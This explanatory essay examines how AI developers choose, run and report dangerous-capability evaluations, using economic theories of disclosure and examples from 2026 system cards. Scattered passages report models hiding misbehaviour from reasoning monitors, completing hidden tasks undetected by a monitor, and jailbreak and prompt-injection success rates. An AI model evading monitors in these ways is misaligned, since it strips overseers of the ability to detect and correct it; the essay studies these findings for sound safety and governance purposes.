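# Self-evaluation by AI developers: who chooses the tests, publishes the results and sets the limits

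## What does it mean for an AI developer to evaluate itself?

An AI developer evaluates itself when it tests its own model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, interprets the results, and uses them to decide whether to release the model. This is normal practice at the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They choose most of the tests, publish the results themselves, and set the limits on acceptable danger. Outside experts and government institutes also test some of these models before release, usually by agreement with the developer.

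The testing is meant to support a *safety claim*, a statement by a developer that a model, a safeguard or a decision keeps a stated risk acceptably low. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, makes a typical claim when it says OpenAI believed that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Evidence for such a claim comes from *evaluations*, which are tests or studies of what an AI model can do, tends to do, and can be made to do. An evaluation can be as simple as a multiple-choice exam or as open-ended as an order to break into a web browser. It is a *first-party evaluation* if the model's developer runs it, and a *third-party evaluation* if the organisation running it neither built nor buys the model.

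An *audit* is broader, because an outside auditor checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that leading AI companies need such audits, with access to training processes, governance records and staff. Without them, it argues, the public must rely on companies "checking their own homework", an approach with a poor record in other industries. That comparison slightly understates the problem, since an AI developer also writes most of the tests and decides what counts as passing.

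### One release, from threat model to decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how the parts of self-evaluation fit together. The two most important documents are the safety framework and the system card. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It concerns only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A *system card*, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

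Self-evaluation begins with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI to do harm and how. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a novice trying to make a known pathogen and an expert trying to make a new one. OpenAI assumes that the novice mainly lacks hands-on laboratory skill, which textbooks don't teach. All four evaluations for the novice case therefore test whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure or supply practical know-how. If novices fail for some other reason, the scores on these tests mean less. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. OpenAI also showed some of its scenarios to outside parties it chose, and it invited 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to a two-day workshop on the expert case.

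A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards during development. Because these thresholds are defined in words and tests produce numbers, OpenAI assigns each automated test a score called an "indicative threshold". Reaching that score is a warning sign.

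SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, wrote the virology test's 322 questions and recommended the scoring rule. It had given the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%; the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI decided to use the test and set the threshold for concern. It rounded the 30.8% to 31%, treated that as an estimate of the 80th percentile, and made it the threshold. Astra scored 55.78%.

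The scoring method can matter as much as the questions. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no marks even if the model could have answered correctly. On a set of 60 questions about practical know-how in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The company used the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. It found Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated the model as High.

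Correcting for refusals is part of *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, training or repeated tries. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which does not refuse such requests. A developer can make a version like this far more easily than an outsider can, which is an advantage of first-party evaluation. OpenAI still describes its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

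Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current Critical-level biology tests, three of which were new. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It called the task difficult and expects to revise the figures. It also retired two older tests. In one, a variable name that included "single_true" had let some interim versions of the model infer how many correct answers to expect. That is a good reason to drop a test, and retiring the two did not change the conclusion, because Astra scored far below the old thresholds on both.

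In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI did not reduce this to one score. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without giving any hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reached its conclusion even though Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened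 target.

On this point, the developer reached a more alarming conclusion than the outside results alone required. The finding also affected the schedule. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. One release doesn't establish a habit, but it is evidence against the view that a company grading itself will always find itself safe.

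OpenAI wrote the system card, including the summaries of outside testers' findings, and released it with the model. The card begins with seven points, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats for readers who want only a page. Most describe improvements, but the fifth is that, in tests that pushed it to do so, Astra could sometimes hide misbehaviour from the software that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI amended the card several times during September and logged the changes. It corrected scores from a misconfigured health test, removed a comparison chart that it thought confusing, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The card's account of the safeguards summarises a longer internal report and omits details that might help attackers.

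That internal report went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive names. Leadership makes every final decision on release and accepts whatever risk remains. It also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

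### Three separate powers

A developer in OpenAI's position holds three powers, which critics and defenders of self-evaluation often treat as one. It chooses the method: the threat model, the test, the amount of elicitation and the scoring. It publishes the results, deciding what appears, when, and in what words. It also sets and enforces the limits, from wording the threshold to deciding whether to release the model.

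The distinction matters because a developer can undermine a safety claim through any one of these powers. A weak test is still weak when its results are published in full. A strong test does the public little good if the developer withholds an unwelcome result, and an accurate report of danger may change nothing if the same executives can raise the limit. A reform aimed at one power can also leave the other two unchanged. For instance, a law requiring every company to publish every result would not improve the tests.

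Hiring or inviting an outside evaluator gives it some of this power, though often less than readers might expect from the word "external". Irregular used three test suites for Astra, at least one of which was Irregular's own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran four evaluations of how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that the institute had limited time, could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. More generally, Brundage and colleagues find that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

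An outside evaluator may also pick its own questions, score the answers by its own rule and publish the results on its own site. It then controls its findings much as a developer controls a system card. It has less reason to flatter the model, but its method may be just as poor, and perhaps nobody will check. It can report that a model is dangerous, but it can't set the limits, because the developer decides what happens next.

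An evaluator is *independent* to the extent that the organisation it evaluates does not fund it, select it, or control what it can access or publish. A government institute, for example, may take no money from a developer but still need its permission to see an unreleased model. The outside reviewers described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are also only partly independent. The company plans to have them comment publicly on its risk reports, and requires this when a report both covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. They also start from a report that Anthropic has written.

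### How the arrangement arose

The present division of labour took shape in less than a year. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, separate from the White House accord of 2026. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run. The commitments listed subjects to test, such as biological and cyber risks, but specified no tests or pass marks. Companies could withhold results on dangerous abilities if they thought disclosing them would be irresponsible.

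The idea that AI developers should bind themselves to thresholds came from an outside evaluator. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces it to METR's own work in 2023, when the group was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A post from that time, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, reprints the company's thanks to ARC Evals for originating the approach. OpenAI followed with a trial version on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first listed version to 17 May 2024.

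Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight set out conditions for halting development. An outside group had supplied the format, and each company set its own numbers and exceptions.

California law now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework like these, but the developers still define its thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

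### Who holds each power in late 2026

The leading developers differ in the details. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. The board approves changes to the policy itself.

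Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are designed to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company investigates. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, it may move the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an early-warning test may prove too easy, but it gives the company control over the warnings meant for it. The company acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes several of the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

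| Power | Who holds it at a typical leading developer | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the method | The developer's staff, who select the threat models, tests and scoring | Supply questions, advise on thresholds, or run their own tests if the developer gives access |
| Publishing the result | The developer, which writes the system card and decides what to leave out | Publish their own findings, within the terms of their contracts |
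| Setting the limit | Senior management or the board: leadership at OpenAI, the board at Anthropic | Comment and advise |
| Enforcing the limit | The chief executive or a delegate at OpenAI; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic | Object in public; the companies' own policies give them no vote |

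## Why is a self-chosen test weaker evidence?

A test result supports a safety claim only to the extent that safe models are more likely than unsafe ones to produce it. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information. If safe and unsafe models pass a test equally often, a pass is no evidence of safety, however hard the test looks. A developer that chooses its own tests can narrow the gap between these pass rates without misreporting anything. It can run several tests and report the best result, or choose a test that unsafe models usually pass. Economists have studied both tactics, mostly with salesmen, prosecutors and drug companies in mind. They have also found conditions under which a self-interested party discloses everything it knows.

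### One pass and the best of five

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so a model picked at random has a 20% chance of being unsafe before testing. Suppose also that safe models pass a test 95% of the time, and unsafe models pass it 50% of the time because testers often fail to draw out a dangerous ability. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with others.

Suppose first that the developer *pre-registers* the test, which means fixing and recording the test, the measure and the pass mark before anyone knows the results. Of the 1,000 models, 760 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones pass, so a model that passes has a 100 in 860 chance of being unsafe, or about 12%. A pass is useful evidence of safety because safe models are 1.9 times as likely as unsafe ones to pass.

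If the developer runs five independent tests of this quality and reports one pass, the result is almost uninformative. An unsafe model fails all five only about 3% of the time, so the developer can report a pass for 194 of the 200 unsafe models and practically all of the safe ones. The chance that a model with a reported pass is unsafe is 19.5%, almost the same as before testing. If the developer pre-registers all five tests and the model passes every one, the chance falls to about 1%.

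| What the developer shows | Safe models that can show it (of 800) | Unsafe models that can show it (of 200) | Chance that such a model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-registered pass | 760 | 100 | 11.6% |
| One pass, the best of two tries | 798 | 150 | 15.8% |
| One pass, the best of five tries | 800 | 194 | 19.5% |
| All five results: five passes | 619 | 6 | 1.0% |
| All five results: four passes, one failure | 163 | 31 | 16.1% |
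| All five results: three passes, two failures | 17 | 63 | 78.5% |

Most of the loss comes early, since even a second try halves the value of a pass. The last row shows the most troubling case, in which a developer with three passes and two failures can publish just one of the passes. A reader who takes it for the only test will estimate the probability of danger at 12%, rather than the 78.5% that the full record supports.

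Selection also hurts developers that don't practise it. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a reported pass was the best of five, the reader should put the chance of danger at about 16%, even if the developer ran only one test and passed it. An honest developer that can't prove its honesty therefore loses about half the credit it earned, which gives it its own reason to want pre-registration.

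The 1% figure depends on the tests being independent, so a model that wrongly passes one is no more likely to wrongly pass the next. Real tests often share a weakness, such as too little elicitation. If all five would miss the same ability, passing all five is little more evidence than passing one.

### When silence gives the answer away

The calculation so far leaves out the reader's suspicion, and a reader who is suspicious enough can force a developer to publish everything. Economists call this the *unravelling* argument. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a closed box. The seller may be vague or silent but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and hold the seller to a guarantee. If the seller announces "at least six", the buyer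 should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by announcing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a seller who gives no number has an empty box. Every seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

The result doesn't depend on competition or repeat business. Grossman chose the case most favourable to concealment, a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

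The strongest theoretical argument for letting AI developers publish their own results is that readers can draw conclusions from what is missing. If readers know that a developer ran five tests but published only three, they should assume the other two went badly. The developer then gains nothing by withholding those results, so no law is needed to make it publish them.

The argument needs strong assumptions, however, and several are doubtful for AI. Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight in their survey of the research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, including that disclosure costs nothing, that sellers know the quality of their own products, that quality has a single clear dimension, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

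Readers often can't tell whether a result exists. Milgrom points out that his theorem in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Certification Design with Common Values*, a paper on how certifiers set their standards, credits Dye (1985) with showing that without such verification, a seller with bad results can pass for one with no results. In the invented test, if readers know that the developer ran it, silence means failure, which puts the chance of danger at 71%. If readers believe that only half of developers run the test, silence puts the chance at 26%. A developer that failed can then look nearly as safe as one that never tested, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet.

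Silence is also weaker evidence of bad results when disclosure is expensive. Dranove and Jin explain that only sellers above a certain quality then find it worthwhile, so middling sellers stay silent along with bad ones. Publishing AI tests can also harm the public, because the details can help attackers. That is a respectable reason for silence, but a reader who accepts it can no longer assume that every missing result is bad.

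A company may also fear that disclosure will harm its whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this fear to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. An AI developer whose model is merely less dangerous than its rivals' could have the same reason to stay quiet.

Readers may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Readers of safety claims get little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a developer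 left out and most dangerous abilities never lead to a visible accident.

Somebody must also be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. Outsiders can check a benchmark score if they have the questions and the model. The claim that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is harder to check because it is vague, like the doctor's boast.

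A legal duty to publish solves some of these problems, but if gathering information costs money, a company that must publish whatever it finds may choose to investigate less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. An AI developer under the same duty might stop testing for a dangerous ability once it suspected that its model had it. Grossman adds that under very broad disclosure laws, sellers who fear lawsuits release so much material that buyers can no longer find what matters. But he urges "extreme caution" in applying his case against such laws where disclosure is costly, as it usually is.

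### A test built to be passed

Even a developer that publishes everything is still free to design the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much a party can gain from this freedom when it must report the result truthfully and the reader knows exactly how the test works. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses the investigation, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The example's numbers apply directly to a developer and a regulator.

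Suppose that both put the chance that a model is safe at 30%, and that the regulator approves any model that is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no test, it approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% of models that are safe. The developer can do better with a worse test. It wants every safe model to pass, and as many unsafe ones as possible, provided that a pass still leaves the regulator at 50%. If a share *x* of unsafe models pass, that condition is

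0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*) ≥ 0.5

which allows *x* to be as high as 3/7. The total pass rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60%. The regulator knows that 70% of models are unsafe, knows that the developer built the test to win approval, and still approves 60% of them. Half of the approved models are unsafe, yet the developer has made no false statement.

The regulator understands what the test result means but gains nothing from it. If it had refused every model without a test, it would have been right 70% of the time. With the developer's test, it is right about all of the 40% of models it refuses and half of the 60% it approves, which also comes to 70%. The developer gets all the benefit of the testing because it designed the test so that a pass is just strong enough evidence for the regulator to approve the model.

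The example also shows that a regulator that can commit to a strict standard can force the developer to use a better test. The highest approval rate the developer can reach is the prior chance of safety divided by the standard for approval, here 0.3/0.5. If the regulator can commit to a standard of 90%, that rate falls to a third, because the developer must now design a test that fewer than one in twenty unsafe models would pass. The regulator's decisions are then right about 97% of the time. The power to set limits therefore matters for the quality of evidence as well as for what happens after the test.

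A trusting audience, by contrast, gives a developer less reason to test. If a regulator already thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe and approves any model it thinks is at least 50% likely to be safe, it will approve this one without a test. Testing could only put that approval at risk, so a developer that cares only about approval has no reason to run an informative test.

The model overstates the developer's influence by assuming complete freedom to fine-tune the test, which no real developer has. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender facing a rational reader can't gain more under any other rules of communication, so 60% is a ceiling. But the model also assumes that the reader knows the test's design and error rates. A reader who mistakes a 3/7 test for a strict one will approve with far more confidence than the evidence deserves. Real developers make many choices that affect error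 rates, from prompts to scoring rules, and outsiders can see only some of them.

A reader may also doubt whether the reported result is the real one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the theory to an official report that may have been influenced without the reader knowing. In the 30% example, suppose that an influenced report always shows a pass. If the regulator thinks the chance of influence is above 3/7, or about 43%, a pass can't raise its confidence that the model is safe to 50%, even if the underlying test is perfect. The regulator then refuses every model, and developers with safe models lose the most. Before a better test can help, a developer must convince readers that it doesn't control the report.

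### When picking the best result does no harm

Selection doesn't always weaken evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) find that the best of several results can be more informative than one chosen at random. Their examples include exams in which candidates choose their own questions. In the French *agrégation*, a competition for teaching posts, a candidate draws two subjects at random and picks the one that suits them better.

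In this model, a score is true quality plus random noise. Taking the highest of several scores raises the average reported score, but a reader who knows the number of tries can subtract the increase. It also changes how widely the reported scores scatter around that average, which no correction can remove. Whether selection helps depends on this change in scatter. The table shows the change for the best of five scores, in standard deviations of a single score.

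| Shape of the noise | Average upward push | Scatter of the best of five (single score = 1) | Effect on an informed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (the bell curve) | 1.16 | 0.67 | Helps |
| Gumbel (a lopsided bell with a longer upper tail) | 1.25 | 1.00 | None |
| Exponential (a long, heavier upper tail) | 1.28 | 1.21 | Harms |

With normal noise, extreme luck is rare, so equally good candidates get similar best scores, and differences between candidates' best scores reflect quality. With exponential noise, the top score is more often the result of extreme luck. When a single score is reported, more selection helps if −log *F* is log-concave and harms if it is log-convex, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the noise. Only the Gumbel distribution meets both conditions.

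Reporting only the best result destroys less evidence when the test is hard. In the earlier case of five tries and one reported pass, nearly all the evidence was lost because almost any model can pass an easy test once in five attempts. Suppose a safe model passes a harder test 40% of the time and an unsafe one 5%. After a pass on a single pre-registered try, the chance that the model is unsafe is 3%. After a pass that is the best of five tries, it is about 6%, so the pass is still strong evidence of safety. Allowing five tries also lets 92% of safe models pass at least once, instead of 40%, and a model that fails all five is 71% likely to be unsafe. A developer that reports its best result on a hard test may therefore be giving the reader a good deal of evidence, provided the number of tries is known.

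Di Tillio and colleagues go further and show that a reader with little time may be better off seeing one selected result than the complete record. If trials are easy to run and the noise is normally distributed, the sender will run a great many, and the best result will reveal quality almost perfectly. This is an argument for short summaries. Milgrom had already predicted that when a buyer can take in only a few results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. OpenAI's short summary for Astra departs from that prediction, since it includes an unfavourable finding.

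These results can't excuse much of what developers might do with undisclosed tests, because they require the reader to know, or correctly work out, how many tries there were. Someone who mistakes the best of five normally distributed scores for a single score will overrate the model by more than one standard deviation on average. The theory also treats test results as repeated draws from one distribution, like attempts at equally difficult questions. But a developer choosing between a biology exam and a hands-on laboratory study is choosing what to measure, and correcting for luck doesn't remove that difference. However the noise behaves, one selected result never contains more information than all the results together, so it is better only for a reader who would find the full set too much work to use.

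### What restores credibility

The theory offers four remedies, each for a different weakness. Pre-registration addresses the problem that readers can't see how many tries a developer made. In medicine, which Kamenica and Gentzkow cite as an especially clear case, major journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any subjects, and departing from the registered design makes the study invalid. An AI developer could likewise list its tests, tools, number of attempts and pass marks before it begins. The list must be complete, because a developer that registers one test and runs four others in private can still report the best of five results.

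Pre-registration doesn't improve a poor test. If unsafe models pass 90% of the time and safe ones 95%, five pre-registered passes lower the probability that a model is unsafe only from 20% to 16%. The reader also needs evidence of how often the test misses a danger, such as results from models known to have the dangerous ability.

Verifiable data counter concealment and vague claims. The apple seller tells the truth because the buyer can count the apples. The equivalent for AI would be access to the logs, the scoring and the model itself, so that somebody else can repeat a test and check the result. Pre-registration and verification work especially well together. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that if the reader knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports, the sender gains nothing from being able to hide the result, because silence about a test that everyone knows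 took place is as bad as a failure.

Liability can work where nobody can verify quality in advance. Grossman's example is a car whose workmanship is hard to inspect but whose breakdowns are obvious. A seller can promise to cover the full cost of a breakdown, which is cheap only if breakdowns are rare. If an AI incident would cost its victims $1 billion, full liability costs a developer $1 million on average when the chance of an incident is one in a thousand, and $100 million when it is one in ten. Buyers who understand this can infer, without any test results, that a seller who insists on less than full cover expects to gain at their expense.

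Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often, and warranties have particular limits in AI. His proof assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of a breakdown, but misuse by customers is one of the main risks of a capable model. It also assumes that the seller can pay, but a company can't lose more than it owns. A promise to pay for disasters on the scale that OpenAI's safety framework covers is therefore worth less than the amount promised, especially if the developer expects such a disaster to bankrupt it.

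The last remedy is disclosure that burdens the developer, and burdens those with something to hide more than others. An equal burden on all developers would only discourage disclosure. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, the standard example, a degree can signal ability because able students find it easier to earn. Inviting hostile experts to attack a model and publish whatever they find could work in the same way, since it does the developer little harm if they find nothing and a great deal if they succeed.

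A developer's finding is more credible when it goes against the developer's interests. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity is an example, since a company would seldom accept a delay for a danger it didn't believe in. But a model that good at hacking is also an impressive product, which weakens the inference. A report of danger is convincing only if the delay and the extra safeguards hurt the developer more than the publicity helps it.

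## How much can the choice of method change a safety result?

A developer chooses its method through a series of decisions, from the threat model to the argument that turns a score into a verdict, and any of them can change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, discloses enough of these decisions for a reader to work out how several of them affected the findings.

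### Deciding what to test, and on which model

A demanding threat model makes an AI look safer, because the AI must be more capable to count as dangerous. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons. CB-2 covers a model that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. Biology experts who worked with the model gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. If Anthropic had a threat model about speeding up a competent weapons team, Mythos 5.1 might have met it with the same ratings.

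Two companies could also rate the same model differently on cybersecurity because they word their criteria differently. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. Anthropic's upper tier requires all three of full autonomy, new offensive techniques and adaptive persistence, and Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 below it.

The choice of tasks can make the same model look more or less capable. METR tested whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, it did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. On open-ended research and conceptual argument, which need more judgement, it stayed below expert level. A developer could therefore have reported an alarming gain or a reassuring shortfall, depending on which of these tasks it ran.

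In tests of safeguards and behaviour, developers often build the tasks from older models' failures, which makes the new model look better by comparison. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra uses jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that attacker models devised against earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that the earlier models are therefore expected to score lower. To check that Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks too, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training. Anthropic similarly warns that when it searches for scenarios in which models misbehave, a lower failure rate may partly mean that researchers haven't found the version of a scenario that would make that particular model fail.

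The developer must also decide which version to test. Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general release. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.8 of 16 markers of progress. Anthropic reported no cyber scores for Fable because Fable's safeguards divert such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, making the two models' performance nearly identical. The Mythos score describes what an attacker would gain if Fable's safeguards failed, rather than what most customers get from Fable.

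For biology, human testers mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final model. Because poor judgement was part of Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2, using the earlier version may have made the model look safer. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence.

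### Running the test

The software around a model, known as *scaffolding* or a *harness*, gives it tools, memory and chances to recover from mistakes. A better harness can raise a score substantially. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an example from ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks. Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99% through a new adapter.

Smaller changes can reverse a ranking. When Anthropic updated its virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they aren't when it treats any score of 0.221 or higher as notable. If the mark were 0.57, they would matter, because the update would have changed which model reached it.

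Models usually score higher on tests of dangerous abilities when testers do more to draw those abilities out. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the highest budget.

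More reasoning doesn't always help, however. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 15% in both settings after a comparable search for the best prompt, though against an older monitor. If Anthropic had tried only one setting, it could have found the new model better or worse than the old one at evading oversight, depending on which setting it chose.

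The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets and whether the developer uses the average score or the best one. Anthropic, working with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at a task that involved analysing and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic compares the model's average with human scores. On the prediction half of the task, that average beat the 90th percentile of human participants, and one of the eight attempts beat the best human. The best attempt may matter more than the average if a weapons developer can tell which attempt worked.

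Giving attackers more tries makes a model's safeguards look weaker. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in an internal test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. At that rate, if every try were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI allows for this in its tests of longer jailbreak conversations, where the model passes only if it resists every attack the attacker is allowed to make.

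### Turning a score into a verdict

A score for dangerous ability means little without a comparison, and a stronger human baseline makes a model look safer. Dyno's 57 participants came from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, which strengthened the baseline, but they were told to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. With a week, they might have done much better, and the model's score would have looked less impressive.

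Developers can also set different thresholds from the same people's scores. On the virology test, Anthropic's threshold is the virologists' average, 22.1%, while OpenAI's is 31%. A score of 25% would therefore be notable by Anthropic's threshold but not by OpenAI's. Mythos 5.1, at 58%, and Astra are far above both thresholds.

The higher the pass mark, the more capable a model must be before a test signals concern. Anthropic sets the pass mark at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, a model must design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses and get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. To reach even "low concern", it must meet all five criteria for all ten viruses. Mythos 5.1 did so for one virus, but a model that did so for nine would also have fallen short.

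The last choice is how to interpret the scores. On both automated tests that Anthropic uses for CB-2, Mythos 5.1 passed at least one mark for notable ability. Anthropic describes each as "necessary but insufficient" evidence, and it judged that the model falls short of CB-2 because human testers found that it rarely produced new ideas and made errors that only experts would catch. That judgement may well be correct, but when a developer uses a test this way, a low score counts as evidence of safety and a high score leaves the decision to the developer, so the test alone can never establish danger. Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 broader biological safeguards, so its judgement isn't always lenient.

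A developer can also judge one model by comparing it with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, concludes that Sonnet 5 doesn't cross the threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument depends on the earlier verdict on Mythos 5 being right, and that verdict was based mainly on staff members' experience of working with Mythos 5.

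### What coding scores reveal

Changes in method are unusually easy to trace in coding scores, because developers publish these scores with most new models. SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test for years, consists of 500 real software problems, and developers have run it in many ways.

| Models | Problems used | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command-line, file-editing and planning tools |
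| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently the same, averaged over 5 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on, averaged over 25 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort, averaged over 5 attempts |
| OpenAI's models from o3-mini | 477 | Averaged over 4 attempts |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command-line, file and submission tools, averaged over 10 attempts |

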